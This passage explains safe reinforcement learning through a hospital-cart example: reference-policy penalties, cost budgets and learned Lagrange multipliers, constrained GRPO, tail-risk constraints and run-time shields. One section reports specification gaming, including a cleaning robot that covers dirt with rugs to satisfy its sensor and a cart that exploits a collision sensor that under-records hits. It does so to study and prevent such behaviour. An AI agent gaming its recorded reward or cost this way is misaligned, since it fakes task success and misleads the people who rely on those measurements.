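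In theory, a trained policy should completely avoid situations that the reference policy never visits, because there is no limit to how bad the worst case can be in them. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited them, because its discriminator received too few updates to recognise them. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits and improved the earlier method's worst-case results. On the COVID and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no unfamiliar situations for any policy, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed rare ones.

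The method that optimises the worst case still had the best worst-case results, including on a chatbot. This is partly to be expected, since the earlier method optimises a looser bound. A fairer test used the traffic and COVID tasks, with 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several levels of correlation with the proxy. Across a wide range of correlations, the worst-case method had the highest average reward and the least variation. The differences between methods shrank as the correlation fell, presumably because a weak proxy gives any method little information about the true reward.

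For the chatbot, Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble, which combines several reward models in the hope that they don't share the same errors. The ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward, and its worst case was lower than their method's.

### The cost of staying close

All these penalties limit improvement as well as damage. On the COVID task, training with the $\chi^2$ penalty achieved only about 11% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. The reference policy imitated real governments' responses. A much better policy would have had to do things those governments rarely did, and the penalty applies equally to unfamiliar behaviour whether it is harmful or better.

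Judging a policy against a reference policy also builds the reference policy's faults into the standard. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a policy that matches a bad reference policy isn't hacking. If the reference cart had hit someone on every tenth trip, a trained cart that did the same might not count as hacking. The faults can grow too, as the cart's collisions did, because the bound applies to the average true reward and not to each feature of it. Staying close to the reference policy doesn't make a pair of rewards unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense either. The policies within a small distance of the reference policy still form a set with volume, so the proxy and the true reward will rank some of them differently.

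Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested what happens when the reference policy is mediocre, such as one that waters only some of the plants on the tomato grid. They trained agents on the proxy with whichever of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties worked best, and compared them with agents trained on a proxy repaired through preferences. The repaired proxy led to better policies, and they concluded that the reference policies weren't good enough for any of the penalties to succeed. Their repair method uses a reference policy only for comparison, so the agent was free to depart from it.

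The comparison isn't quite even, because the repair also used simulated preference labels and the penalties didn't. A designer who has a good reference policy but nobody to label comparisons may still prefer a penalty, though labels are probably worth the expense if the reference policy is poor.

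## Penalties and constraints in training

With the penalty for straying from a reference policy, the hospital cart hit more people than before. Designers can target collisions directly by penalizing each one or by setting a cost budget, which here limits the average number of collisions the policy may cause per trip.

### A penalty is a price

With a penalty of $c$ per collision, the cart's short route returns $6-0.05c$ and its long route returns 2.

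| Collision penalty | Short route | Long route | Best policy | Collisions per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Short route | 50 |
| 79 | 2.05 | 2 | Short route | 50 |
| 80 | 2 | 2 | Any mix of the two | 0 to 50 |
| 81 | 1.95 | 2 | Long route | 0 |
| 1,000 | −44 | 2 | Long route | 0 |

Each collision subtracts a penalty from the cart's reward. Depending on the size of the penalty, the cart earns the most by taking the risky route on every trip or on none, so its collision rate is 5% or 0%. Suppose most collisions are harmless bumps and the hospital would accept one on 1% of trips. No penalty reliably produces that rate. At a penalty of exactly 80, every mix of routes earns the same reward, so training does not favor the mix that would produce a 1% collision rate.

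A budget of 1% limits the collision rate directly. A cart that takes the short route on a share $p$ of its trips has a collision rate of $0.05p$, which stays within the budget as long as $p$ is at most 0.2. Its return is $2+4p$, so the best policy within the budget takes the short route on 20% of trips and returns 2.8.

The budget also has the same effect when the units of the reward change. Logging time in seconds instead of steps raised the penalty at which the cart changes route, but under a 1% budget the best policy still takes the short route on 20% of trips.

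### From a budget to a multiplier

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds one or more cost functions $C_k$ to the ordinary model, each with a budget $d_k$:

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k\quad\text{for every }k$$

Here $J_R$ is the policy's average return and $J_{C_k}$ is its average total of cost $k$. An ordinary decision process always has a best policy that never chooses at random, but in a constrained one the best policy may need to choose at random. In the cart example, always taking the short route exceeds the budget and always taking the long one leaves it unused, so the best policy chooses between them at random.

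Most training algorithms can only maximise a single number, so engineers combine the reward and the cost into one expression, the Lagrangian. With one constraint, it is

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. Suppose an opponent picks $\lambda$ to minimize the expression. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can lower the expression without limit by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is within budget, the opponent does best by setting $\lambda$ to zero (or to anything, if the policy uses the budget exactly), and the expression equals the return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return within the budget.

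For the cart, the return is $2+4p$ and the excess over the budget is $0.05p-0.01$, which gives

$$\mathcal L(p,\lambda)=2+0.01\lambda+(4-0.05\lambda)\,p$$

When $\lambda$ is below 80, the last bracket is positive, so the best choice is $p=1$ and the value is $6-0.04\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 80, the best choice is $p=0$ and the value is $2+0.01\lambda$. The value therefore falls until $\lambda=80$ and rises after that. Its minimum is 2.8, the same as the return of the best policy within the budget.

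The hospital can also use the multiplier to estimate how much return it gives up by keeping its budget at 1%. Raising the budget to 2% would let the cart take the short route on 40% of trips and increase the return by 0.8, to 3.6. This gain is the multiplier times the extra budget, 80 × 0.01.

Nobody needs to know the 80 in advance, because the algorithm searches for it during training:

1. Run the current policy and measure its reward and its cost.
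2. Update the policy to earn more of the combined reward $R-\lambda C$.
3. Change the multiplier to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and return to step 1.

The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy is under budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes the multiplier as a learned price.

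### Oscillation and violations during training

Suppose the cart's multiplier starts at 0 with a step size of 90, each round of training covers 100 trips, and the cart immediately switches to whichever route is better under the current multiplier. A round of short trips is 4 percentage points over budget and raises the multiplier by 3.6, while a round of long trips is 1 point under and lowers it by 0.9.

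| Round | Multiplier | Route | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short | 5% |
| 2 | 3.6 | Short | 5% |
| … | … | Short | 5% |
| 23 | 79.2 | Short | 5% |
| 24 | 82.8 | Long | 0% |
| 25 | 81.9 | Long | 0% |
| 26 | 81.0 | Long | 0% |
| 27 | 80.1 | Long | 0% |
| 28 | 79.2 | Short | 5% |

From round 23 on, the cart repeats a cycle of one round on the short route and four on the long one. Over the cycle, it takes the short route on 20% of trips, which is the right share. But no single round has the right policy, so a designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets a cart that either always crosses the ward or never does.

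The cart also collides about 115 times in the first 23 rounds, when the budget would have allowed 23 collisions. This does no harm in a simulator, but it would matter a great deal if the cart were learning in a working hospital. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports the same pattern. Its agent at first followed demand closely but broke its temperature limits, and came within them only as the multipliers grew.

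A larger step size shortens this phase. At a step size of 900, the multiplier passes 80 after three rounds. But a real policy needs time to respond to a change in the multiplier. If the cart took ten more rounds to change its route, the multiplier would climb to 468, and the cart would then avoid the ward for 54 rounds while the multiplier fell and the policy adjusted. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports such swings in both cost and multiplier with neural-network policies, and that intermediate policies often break the constraint even when the final one meets it.

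That work borrows its remedy, a PID controller, from control engineering. The plain update responds only to the excess that has built up so far. A PID controller also responds to the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing, so the penalty rises as soon as violations begin and eases off before the policy overshoots. This adds settings that engineers must tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied one of them on a simulated task in which a car pushes a box, and the violation rate went from about 51% to nearly 100%. *LOCU* (2026) found that with several constraints at once, only a narrow range of settings kept the constrained quantities reasonably steady near their limits.

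Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the instability to the Lagrangian, which is linear in the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimizes the Lagrangian is zero if the policy is under budget and as large as the designer allows if it is over, so it jumps when the policy crosses its budget. They replace the Lagrangian with an expression that avoids this jump, and their policies met their budgets on average in all six test settings.

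Besides a slow multiplier, violations during training can occur because the algorithm underestimates the cost that will follow an action. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies this underestimation as a key factor. Its method records dangerous states and adds an extra cost for returning to them.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the slow multiplier and add a fast correction that is active only while the policy exceeds its cost limit. The correction is weaker where a small change in the policy has a large effect on the cost, so that the policy doesn't overshoot. They tested the method on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 per run. Its average cost stayed under the limit on all nine, and on the four navigation tasks it earned more reward than any other method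 that met the limit. On HalfCheetah, a running task, three other methods also met the limit and earned over a third more reward. Belouadah and colleagues warn that the correction becomes less effective when costs are sparse, because the estimates are then noisy. The cart's collisions, at one in 20 short trips, would probably be a hard case.

### Searching for penalty weights in a video game

The cart has only one unwanted event and one penalty to set. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when there are more of each. Most of the work took place at Ubisoft, a video game company that wanted computer-controlled characters to behave in particular ways. In a small arena, a character had to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of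 the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time.

The researchers first tried penalties. They gave each one seven possible weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the main reward's scale, and trained an agent on every combination of weights.

| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met every requirement and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
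| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The agents met the requirement to look at the marker at every weight, because doing so hardly interferes with walking to the goal. But lava lies in the way, and the agents walked through it at low weights and neglected the goal at high weights.

Roy and colleagues then replaced the penalties with constraints. Each cost was 1 on any step where the character did the unwanted thing and 0 otherwise, so the constraint limited the share of time spent doing it, such as 1% in lava. A designer can choose this limit without knowing the scale of the reward. Agents trained with any one of five requirements learned to meet it and reach the goal. Agents trained with all five at once met every requirement but never learned to reach the goal. They had found some trivial behaviour that met the requirements, and any step towards the goal would have violated one.

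Two additions fixed this. The first was a constraint requiring the character to reach its goal in at least 99% of runs. The second used that constraint's multiplier to strengthen the ordinary reward for progress, to guide the agent while it was still failing. With both additions, the agents met all five requirements and reached the goal. The method also worked on a much larger map with buildings, mountains and jump pads, with four requirements and up to 50 million training steps.

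They also capped the multipliers by making them shares of a fixed total. In one test, they gave an agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one three quarters of the way through training. Without the cap, the multiplier had grown so large by then that learning collapsed.

The comparison somewhat favours constraints, because the penalty agents trained for only 3 million steps, against 10 million for the agents with five constraints, and had no equivalent of the extra success requirement. A constrained agent also trains on a weighted sum at any moment, so a finer search might well have found fixed weights that worked. But that search would have needed even more than 343 training runs, while the constrained method found suitable weights within a single run.

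### The case against fixed penalties, and the reply

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, generalise the argument to all of deep learning. They argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement, partly because the right penalty may not exist. In their example, the aim is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is $x=\pi/6$, where $\sin x$ is exactly 0.5 and $\cos x$ is about 0.87.

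The penalised version minimises $\cos x+c\sin x$. This curve is concave, like a hill, so its lowest point is at one of its ends. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x=\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at $x=0$, where $\sin x$ is 0 but $\cos x$ has its worst value, 1. If $c=1$, both ends give the same value, which is still lower than the value at $\pi/6$.

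The cart is a milder case. Because it can mix its two routes, its possible results lie on a straight line between the results of each route alone, and at a penalty of 80 the right mix is at least tied for best. If its network could only represent policies that always take the same route, the cart could not use that mix at all.

The plain Lagrangian algorithm doesn't settle on $\pi/6$ either. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier's movements, much as a PID controller does, and the method then found the right answer at every limit they tried.

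The second reason Ramirez and colleagues give is the effort of tuning. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. With a learned multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%. The penalty that met the requirement most closely had an accuracy of 74%. Learning the multiplier added about 5% to the training time. They acknowledge that a finer search between the 14th and 15th weights would probably have found a penalty that worked.

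Their third reason is accountability. An auditor can check whether a limit of 1% is met, and raising it to 2% is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty from 100 to 70 looks like routine tuning, even though it would send the cart back through the ward.

Ramirez and colleagues also set out the case for penalties. Many quantities, such as the smoothness of a ride, are preferences with no natural threshold, so a penalty suits them better than a constraint. Penalties need no extra machinery, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Constrained training can oscillate, and a policy that meets its limit in training may exceed it on new data, though a penalised policy has the same problem.

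Experiments support part of this reply. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found Lagrangian methods very sensitive to the multiplier's step size, while its own penalty-based method gave almost identical results for any sufficiently large penalty factor. The cart suggests when this should happen. If the hospital wants no collisions at all, every penalty above 80 leads to the same best policy, and a designer who picks 1,000 needn't know where the threshold is. Fine tuning matters when the acceptable rate lies somewhere between the extremes, or when a very large penalty would teach an untrained agent never to move. (Engineers who trained agents to run cooling plants had trouble setting penalties too.)

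### Learned multipliers for large models

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, applied the approach to GRPO, a common method for training language models. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers that scored above average more likely.

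Constrained GRPO, a method from Girgis and colleagues, standardises the reward and each cost separately within a group of answers, then applies the multipliers that set their weights. Combining the reward and costs into one score before standardising, which is the more obvious approach, distorts those weights. If one answer in a group of 16 breaks a rule, and each violation counts as 1 and compliance as 0, the standard deviation of that cost is about 0.24. Next to a reward with a standard deviation of 1, the rule then carries about a quarter of the weight that its multiplier implies. Changing one multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the combined score, and with it the weight of every other term.

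The method was tested on a model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's path from camera images. The constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the correct direction of travel, each in 99% of scenes. The table gives results on difficult real scenes that the model had not trained on. A scene's overall score is zero if the car breaks any of these rules or runs a red light.

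| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Correct direction | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Fixed equal weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 95.4% | 49.0% |
| Fixed weights, tuned by hand | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 89.0% | 62.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
| Constrained GRPO | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 79.6% | 77.4% |

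Reinforcement learning with fixed weights made the car faster and less safe than before. With both methods that used learned multipliers, the car made somewhat less progress but followed the rules more often. PPO-Lagrangian, an older algorithm that uses an extra network to predict future reward and cost, did better on collisions and had the higher overall score on a second set of synthetic scenes, 53.6% against 51.6%. Using the overall score as the reward for GRPO gave only 61.2%, probably because a car that breaks one rule earns nothing for improving on the others.

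Neither constrained method met all three 99% targets. On the synthetic scenes, the car trained with Constrained GRPO avoided at-fault collisions only 85.3% of the time. The algorithm only aims to satisfy the constraints during training, and these scenes were harder than most of its training scenes.

In a second test, Girgis and colleagues rewarded language models for short answers to school mathematics problems and made correctness a constraint. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, got 88.7% right. A method that balanced the same goals without a constraint got 76.8% right, with answers half as long. PPO-Lagrangian did about as well as the constrained model, at 89.1%, with somewhat longer answers.

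### Limits on averages, bad runs and single states

A limit on average harm permits severe harm if it is rare enough. Suppose a bump counts as 1 unit of harm and a serious injury as 1,000, and the hospital allows an average of 0.01 units per trip. A cart that bumps someone once every 100 trips meets this limit exactly, and so does a cart that seriously injures someone once every 100,000 trips and causes no other harm.

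Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that the best policy under an average budget may combine occasional catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time. They propose to constrain only the part of each run's cost that exceeds a limit $b$:

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\ \text{cost of the run}-b)\big]\le 0$$

If $b$ is 1 unit per trip, the cart that bumps people never exceeds it. The cart that injures someone exceeds it by 999 on each trip with an injury, and harmless trips don't offset that excess. The agent's decisions must also depend on how much of its limit it has used, since the same risk may be acceptable early in a run but not later. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore add this amount to the state.

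One study compared the two kinds of constraint on a task where a simulated car drives past hazards to a goal, with a limit of 25 per run.

| Constraint | Return | Average cost | Runs over 25 | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the average | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| On the excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

The car with the average budget stayed within it on average but exceeded 25 on more than a third of its runs. The constraint on the excess prevented most of these overruns and reduced the return by 2%. Some remained because the algorithm works with estimates and allows a small tolerance.

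A stricter approach limits the expected cost from every state. Once the cart has entered the ward, its risk of a collision is 5%, so a 1% limit in every state would rule out the short route. The average budget allows that route on a fifth of trips. Limiting every state requires a separate multiplier for each one, usually supplied by a second neural network. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this makes the oscillations worse. One reason is that the network generalises from dangerous states to safe ones nearby and sets their multipliers too high.

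### When the cost is measured badly

All of these methods limit the cost that the system records. If the cart hits someone on 5% of trips by the short route but its bumper registers only one collision in five, the recorded collision rate is 1%, and the cart can take the short route on every trip and stay within its budget. If the bumper misses only glancing contact, training will favour ways of crossing the ward that cause glancing collisions, which is a form of reward hacking that exploits the recorded cost instead of the reward.

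Raising the penalty multiplier may not make an agent safer. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example for agents that learn from a model of their environment. A safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, an unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the cost budget is 0. The harm is rare and never occurred in the data, so the model predicts no cost for either action, and the agent picks the unsafe one. The real costs raise the multiplier every round, but the agent's update multiplies it by a predicted cost of 0, so the agent has no reason to change however high the multiplier gets.

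Penalties also cover only the misbehaviour that their designer knows about. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated robot to clean up four patches of dirt, using a reward from a sensor that counted squares with no visible dirt. The robot covered two patches with rugs and took nothing to the bin. Osei then added a fixed penalty of 2 for covering dirt and another of 2 for ending a run with undelivered dirt. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two patches, but Osei reports that it ended the run still carrying a third.

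The second robot also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not fully explain its better behavior. Both robots worked in a single room layout. Osei proved that, in this small environment, the sensor's gain always equals the dirt delivered plus the cost. A hard cap of $K$ on the cost would therefore guarantee, on every run, that the delivered dirt falls short of the sensor's gain by at most $K$. The proof relies on a complete list of the ways to make dirt disappear from the sensor. If the robot could also push dirt under the bin, doing so would add nothing to the cost.

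## Guard rails that block actions at run time

Under a collision budget of 1%, the best policy for the hospital cart crosses the ward on a fifth of its trips. It picks those trips at random, so the ward is sometimes occupied when the cart enters. A guard rail connected to the door sensor can check the ward on every trip. When the ward is occupied, the guard rail blocks the route through it and sends the cart the long way.

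Suppose the sensor never makes a mistake and nobody enters the ward while the cart is inside. The cart then takes the long route on 20% of trips, so its average return is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, and it never hits anyone. A large collision penalty also prevents collisions, but only by keeping the cart out of the ward altogether, for a return of 2. The guard rail does better because it uses information that the policy doesn't have.

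| Guard rail | Trips by the long route | Return | Collisions per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6 | 50 |
| Perfect door sensor | 20% | 5.2 | 0 |
| Sensor misses one occupied ward in ten | 18% | 5.28 | 5 |
| Sensor raises a false alarm for one empty ward in ten | 28% | 4.88 | 0 |
| Ward always closed to the cart | 100% | 2 | 0 |

If the sensor misses one occupied ward in ten, the cart enters an occupied ward on 2% of trips and hits someone on a quarter of those, or 0.5% of all trips. Each miss saves a detour and the reward doesn't count collisions, so the return rises slightly, from 5.2 to 5.28, and an engineer who monitored only the return would think the cart was doing better.

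### Limits, masks and replacements

The simplest guard rail is a fixed limit, such as a top speed that applies to a hospital cart everywhere. It needs no model of the environment, but a limit low enough for a crowded ward also slows the cart in empty corridors.

An action mask sets the policy's probability for each action forbidden in the current state to zero and rescales the rest. If the policy gives 60% to going forward, 30% to turning left and 10% to stopping, and the mask forbids going forward, the probabilities of turning left and stopping become 75% and 25%.

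A shield can supply this mask, so that the policy chooses only among safe actions (a pre-shield). It can also let the policy choose freely and replace the action if it is unsafe (a post-shield). Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define both in terms of risk. The risk of an action $a$ in state $s$ is the probability of breaking the safety rule if the agent takes $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. With a risk threshold $\delta$, the two shields are

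$$\text{pre}(s)=\{a:\text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta\},\qquad \text{post}(s,a)=\begin{cases}a&\text{if }\text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta\\ f(s,a)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The designer chooses the replacement rule $f$, which can be to brake every time, to pick the action with the lowest risk, or to pick the safe action with the highest estimated return.

Masks require a training algorithm that accepts them. A post-shield works with any algorithm, although replacing actions can distort what the policy learns.

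### Computing a shield

A guard rail that checks only whether the next move causes a collision is not enough, because a moving cart needs room to stop. Engineers therefore compute a shield in four steps:

1. Write the safety rule.
2. Build an abstract model of the environment.
3. Find the states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever.
4. Allow only actions that lead to another of these states.

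One possible rule is that a cart must never hit a closed door. A cart that never moves satisfies this rule, so a rule can also include a deadline. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes.

The model needs only the features that affect safety, which here are the cart's speed and the number of free squares before the door. It can leave out the cart's load and destination. Suppose the top speed is 3 squares per step. At each step the cart speeds up by 1, keeps its speed or slows down by 1, and then moves the number of squares given by its new speed.

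The third step works backwards from the collision. In round 1, the algorithm marks every state in which all actions cause an immediate collision. At speed 3 with one free square, for example, the cart can slow only to 2, which is still too fast. In round 2, the algorithm marks every state in which all actions lead to a collision or to a state it has already marked. At speed 3 with two free squares, the cart can slow to 2 and avoid hitting the door on that move, but it is then at speed 2 with no free squares, a state the algorithm marked in round 1. In round 3, it finds no new states to mark, so the search ends.

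| Speed | No free squares | 1 free square | 2 free squares | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Dangerous (round 1) | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | Dangerous (round 1) | Dangerous (round 1) | Dangerous (round 2) | Safe |

Suppose the cart is moving at speed 2 with three free squares ahead. If it speeds up to 3, it uses all three squares and ends the step just short of the door. A guard rail that checks only one step ahead would allow this, and the cart would crash on the next step whatever it did. The shield blocks the action because it leads to a dangerous state, but it allows the cart to keep its speed or slow down.

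When the environment can act, the algorithm treats it as an opponent in a game. The algorithm marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads to danger. In the drone example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the wind can push the drone off course. In one cell near buildings, a gust can cause a crash whether the drone flies north or east, so the cell is dangerous even though the drone hasn't hit anything. The algorithm also finds cells from which the wind can force a crash two or three steps later.

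This search takes time proportional to the size of the model. The best current methods can handle billions of states, but realistic environments may have far more. Pranger and Könighofer's software for standard training programs stores every state individually, so it works only for small models.

### What the guarantee rests on

If the model is correct and the cart starts in a safe state, the shield guarantees that the cart never hits the door under any policy, trained or untrained. The guarantee also requires a correct rule, accurate sensors and an available safe action.

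A guard rail enforces only the rules its designers wrote down, so a rule against entering an occupied ward does not prevent collisions in the corridor. The model can also be wrong. The door guard rail assumes that an empty ward stays empty while the cart crosses it, and the braking model assumes that the cart can always slow by 1. If a wet floor kept the cart from slowing that much, some states marked safe would be dangerous.

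The sensors must identify the right state in the model. With Pranger and Könighofer's software, the designer writes a function that converts each observation into a model state. If the function reports three free squares when there are only two, the shield applies the rules for the wrong state.

Finally, a shield can keep the agent safe only if a safe action is available. A shield that takes over when the cart is already at speed 3 with two free squares ahead can't prevent the crash. In such states, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield offers the actions with the lowest risk, though that risk may still be high.

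Shields perform very well when all these conditions hold. In one test, a drone had to deliver a package while avoiding a second drone. The shield used a model in which the second drone was trying to hit the first. The agent with a shield never broke the safety rule during training and learned the task much faster than the agent without one, which eventually earned a similar reward but only after many violations. Pranger and Könighofer ran a similar test with a patrolling opponent on a grid, and their unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

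These tests show little about what happens when the shield's model is wrong. In the grid test, software generated the model directly from the environment's definition, so the two matched exactly, but a hospital has no such definition from which to generate a model.

### Allowing a small risk

Treating the environment as an opponent can make a shield far too cautious. If the cart's brakes might fail on any step, the worst case is that they fail on every step, so a moving cart is never guaranteed to stop. The only safe state is standing still, so the shield never lets the cart move.

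A probabilistic shield uses the probability of failure instead. Suppose the brakes fail to slow the cart on 1% of attempts, independently each time. The table gives the risk of each action at speed 2 with three free squares, assuming the cart brakes from then on.

| Action | Next state if it works | Shield with perfect brakes | Risk with 1% brake failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 3 | Speed 3, no free squares | Blocks it | 100% |
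| Keep speed 2 | Speed 2, 1 free square | Allows it | 2.0% |
| Slow to 1 | Speed 1, 2 free squares | Allows it | 0.02% |

If the cart keeps its speed, it has to brake successfully twice in a row, so its risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.99%. A shield with a 5% threshold allows this, while one with a 1% threshold makes the cart slow down at once.

Designers usually calculate the risk over a limited number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Over unlimited time, even a tiny risk at each step eventually leads to an accident, so the shield would again block almost every action.

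*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a test in which wind had a 5% chance of moving a drone off course at each step. The shields looked 20 steps ahead. With risk thresholds of 3% and 5%, the drone flew between two buildings but kept a little further from them than an unshielded drone did. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way round the buildings and earned less reward. The agents that were allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one allowed none.

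Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on a grid where the agent could slip into lava. With either shield, the agent fell only a few times and earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

### From a threshold to a budget

A threshold on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a task in which the probability of failure within four steps must not exceed 10%. To meet this limit, the agent can take a certain risky action at most once. But the shield allows the action at every step, because the agent could still meet the limit from then on by acting carefully. If the action had a 10% risk each time, an agent that took it four times would fail with probability $1-0.9^4$, or about 34%.

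The cart's short route poses the same problem over many trips. If the cart has no door sensor, the short route carries a 5% risk per trip. A shield with a 5% threshold always allows it, and a shield with a 1% threshold always blocks it. Neither shield produces the mix of routes that makes the best use of a 1% risk budget.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, address this with a shield that changes the probabilities of actions instead of blocking them one by one. It keeps track of how much expected cost the agent may still incur. If the policy's proposed mix of actions would exceed that budget, the shield mixes in a backup action with just enough probability to bring the expected cost back down. If the cart always proposed the short route under a 1% budget, the shield would switch it to the long route with probability

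$$\lambda=\frac{0.05-0.01}{0.05-0}=0.8$$

The cart would then take the short route on 20% of trips, the same share as the best policy under that budget.

The method doesn't need a model of the environment. Instead, it trains a network, the cost critic, to estimate the lowest future cost that the agent can achieve after each action. If these estimates are never wrong by more than $\Delta$, the expected cost stays below

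$$d+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

where $d$ is the budget and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. This bound can be very loose. With $\gamma_c=0.99$ and estimates that are off by up to 0.1, it allows a cost of 20 above the budget. The budgets in the experiments were only 5 or 10, so at that level of error the experiments would be better evidence of safety than the bound.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. It exceeded its budget only occasionally and by small amounts, including early in training. On a task where a simple robot must reach a goal among hazards, it earned less reward than two constrained training methods that exceeded the budget. One competing method stayed within its budget more reliably on the two goal tasks but earned almost no reward. The proof that the shield doesn't exclude the best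 policy covers only environments where actions have predictable results.

### When the model is an estimate

Engineers often estimate a shield's probabilities from data. Suppose they test the door sensor 50 times with people in the ward and it detects them every time. The best single estimate of its miss rate is 0, and a shield built on that estimate would treat every all-clear signal as certain. But a sensor that misses 5% of the time would still pass all 50 tests about one time in 13.

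*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a range that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield uses the worst value in every range. After $n$ tests without a miss, the upper end of a 95% range for the probability of a miss is $1-0.025^{1/n}$.

| Tests without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate | Highest plausible collision risk per trip |
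|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% | 0.36% |
| 183 | 2.0% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.018% |

The last column assumes that the engineers know the other two probabilities, a 20% chance that a ward is occupied and a 25% chance of a collision in an occupied ward. If the hospital accepted one collision in 1,000 trips, the engineers would need 183 tests without a miss before the shield could let the cart through at every clear signal.

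This shield also keeps a budget, but for the probability of breaking the rule. At each step, the agent assigns a share of the budget to each possible next state. The average of these shares must not exceed the current budget, even under the worst plausible probabilities of reaching those states. This prevents the agent from repeatedly taking a small risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows meets the limit under those probabilities. They also prove that the shield allows every policy that meets the limit if it uses exact risk values.

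The researchers tested the method on two versions of each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. When samples were limited, shields built on single estimates often earned high rewards but missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met that level wherever the researchers could build them. With few samples, they earned lower rewards, and sometimes the probability ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the required level. With more data, their rewards approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities.

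The evaluation was small, with three random seeds and 15 episodes per test. An agent that failed in 5% of episodes would get through 15 without a failure almost half the time. The guarantee also requires the designers to either know which events are possible or assume a minimum probability for any event that is, because data alone can't prove that an unobserved event is impossible.

### Filters for continuous control

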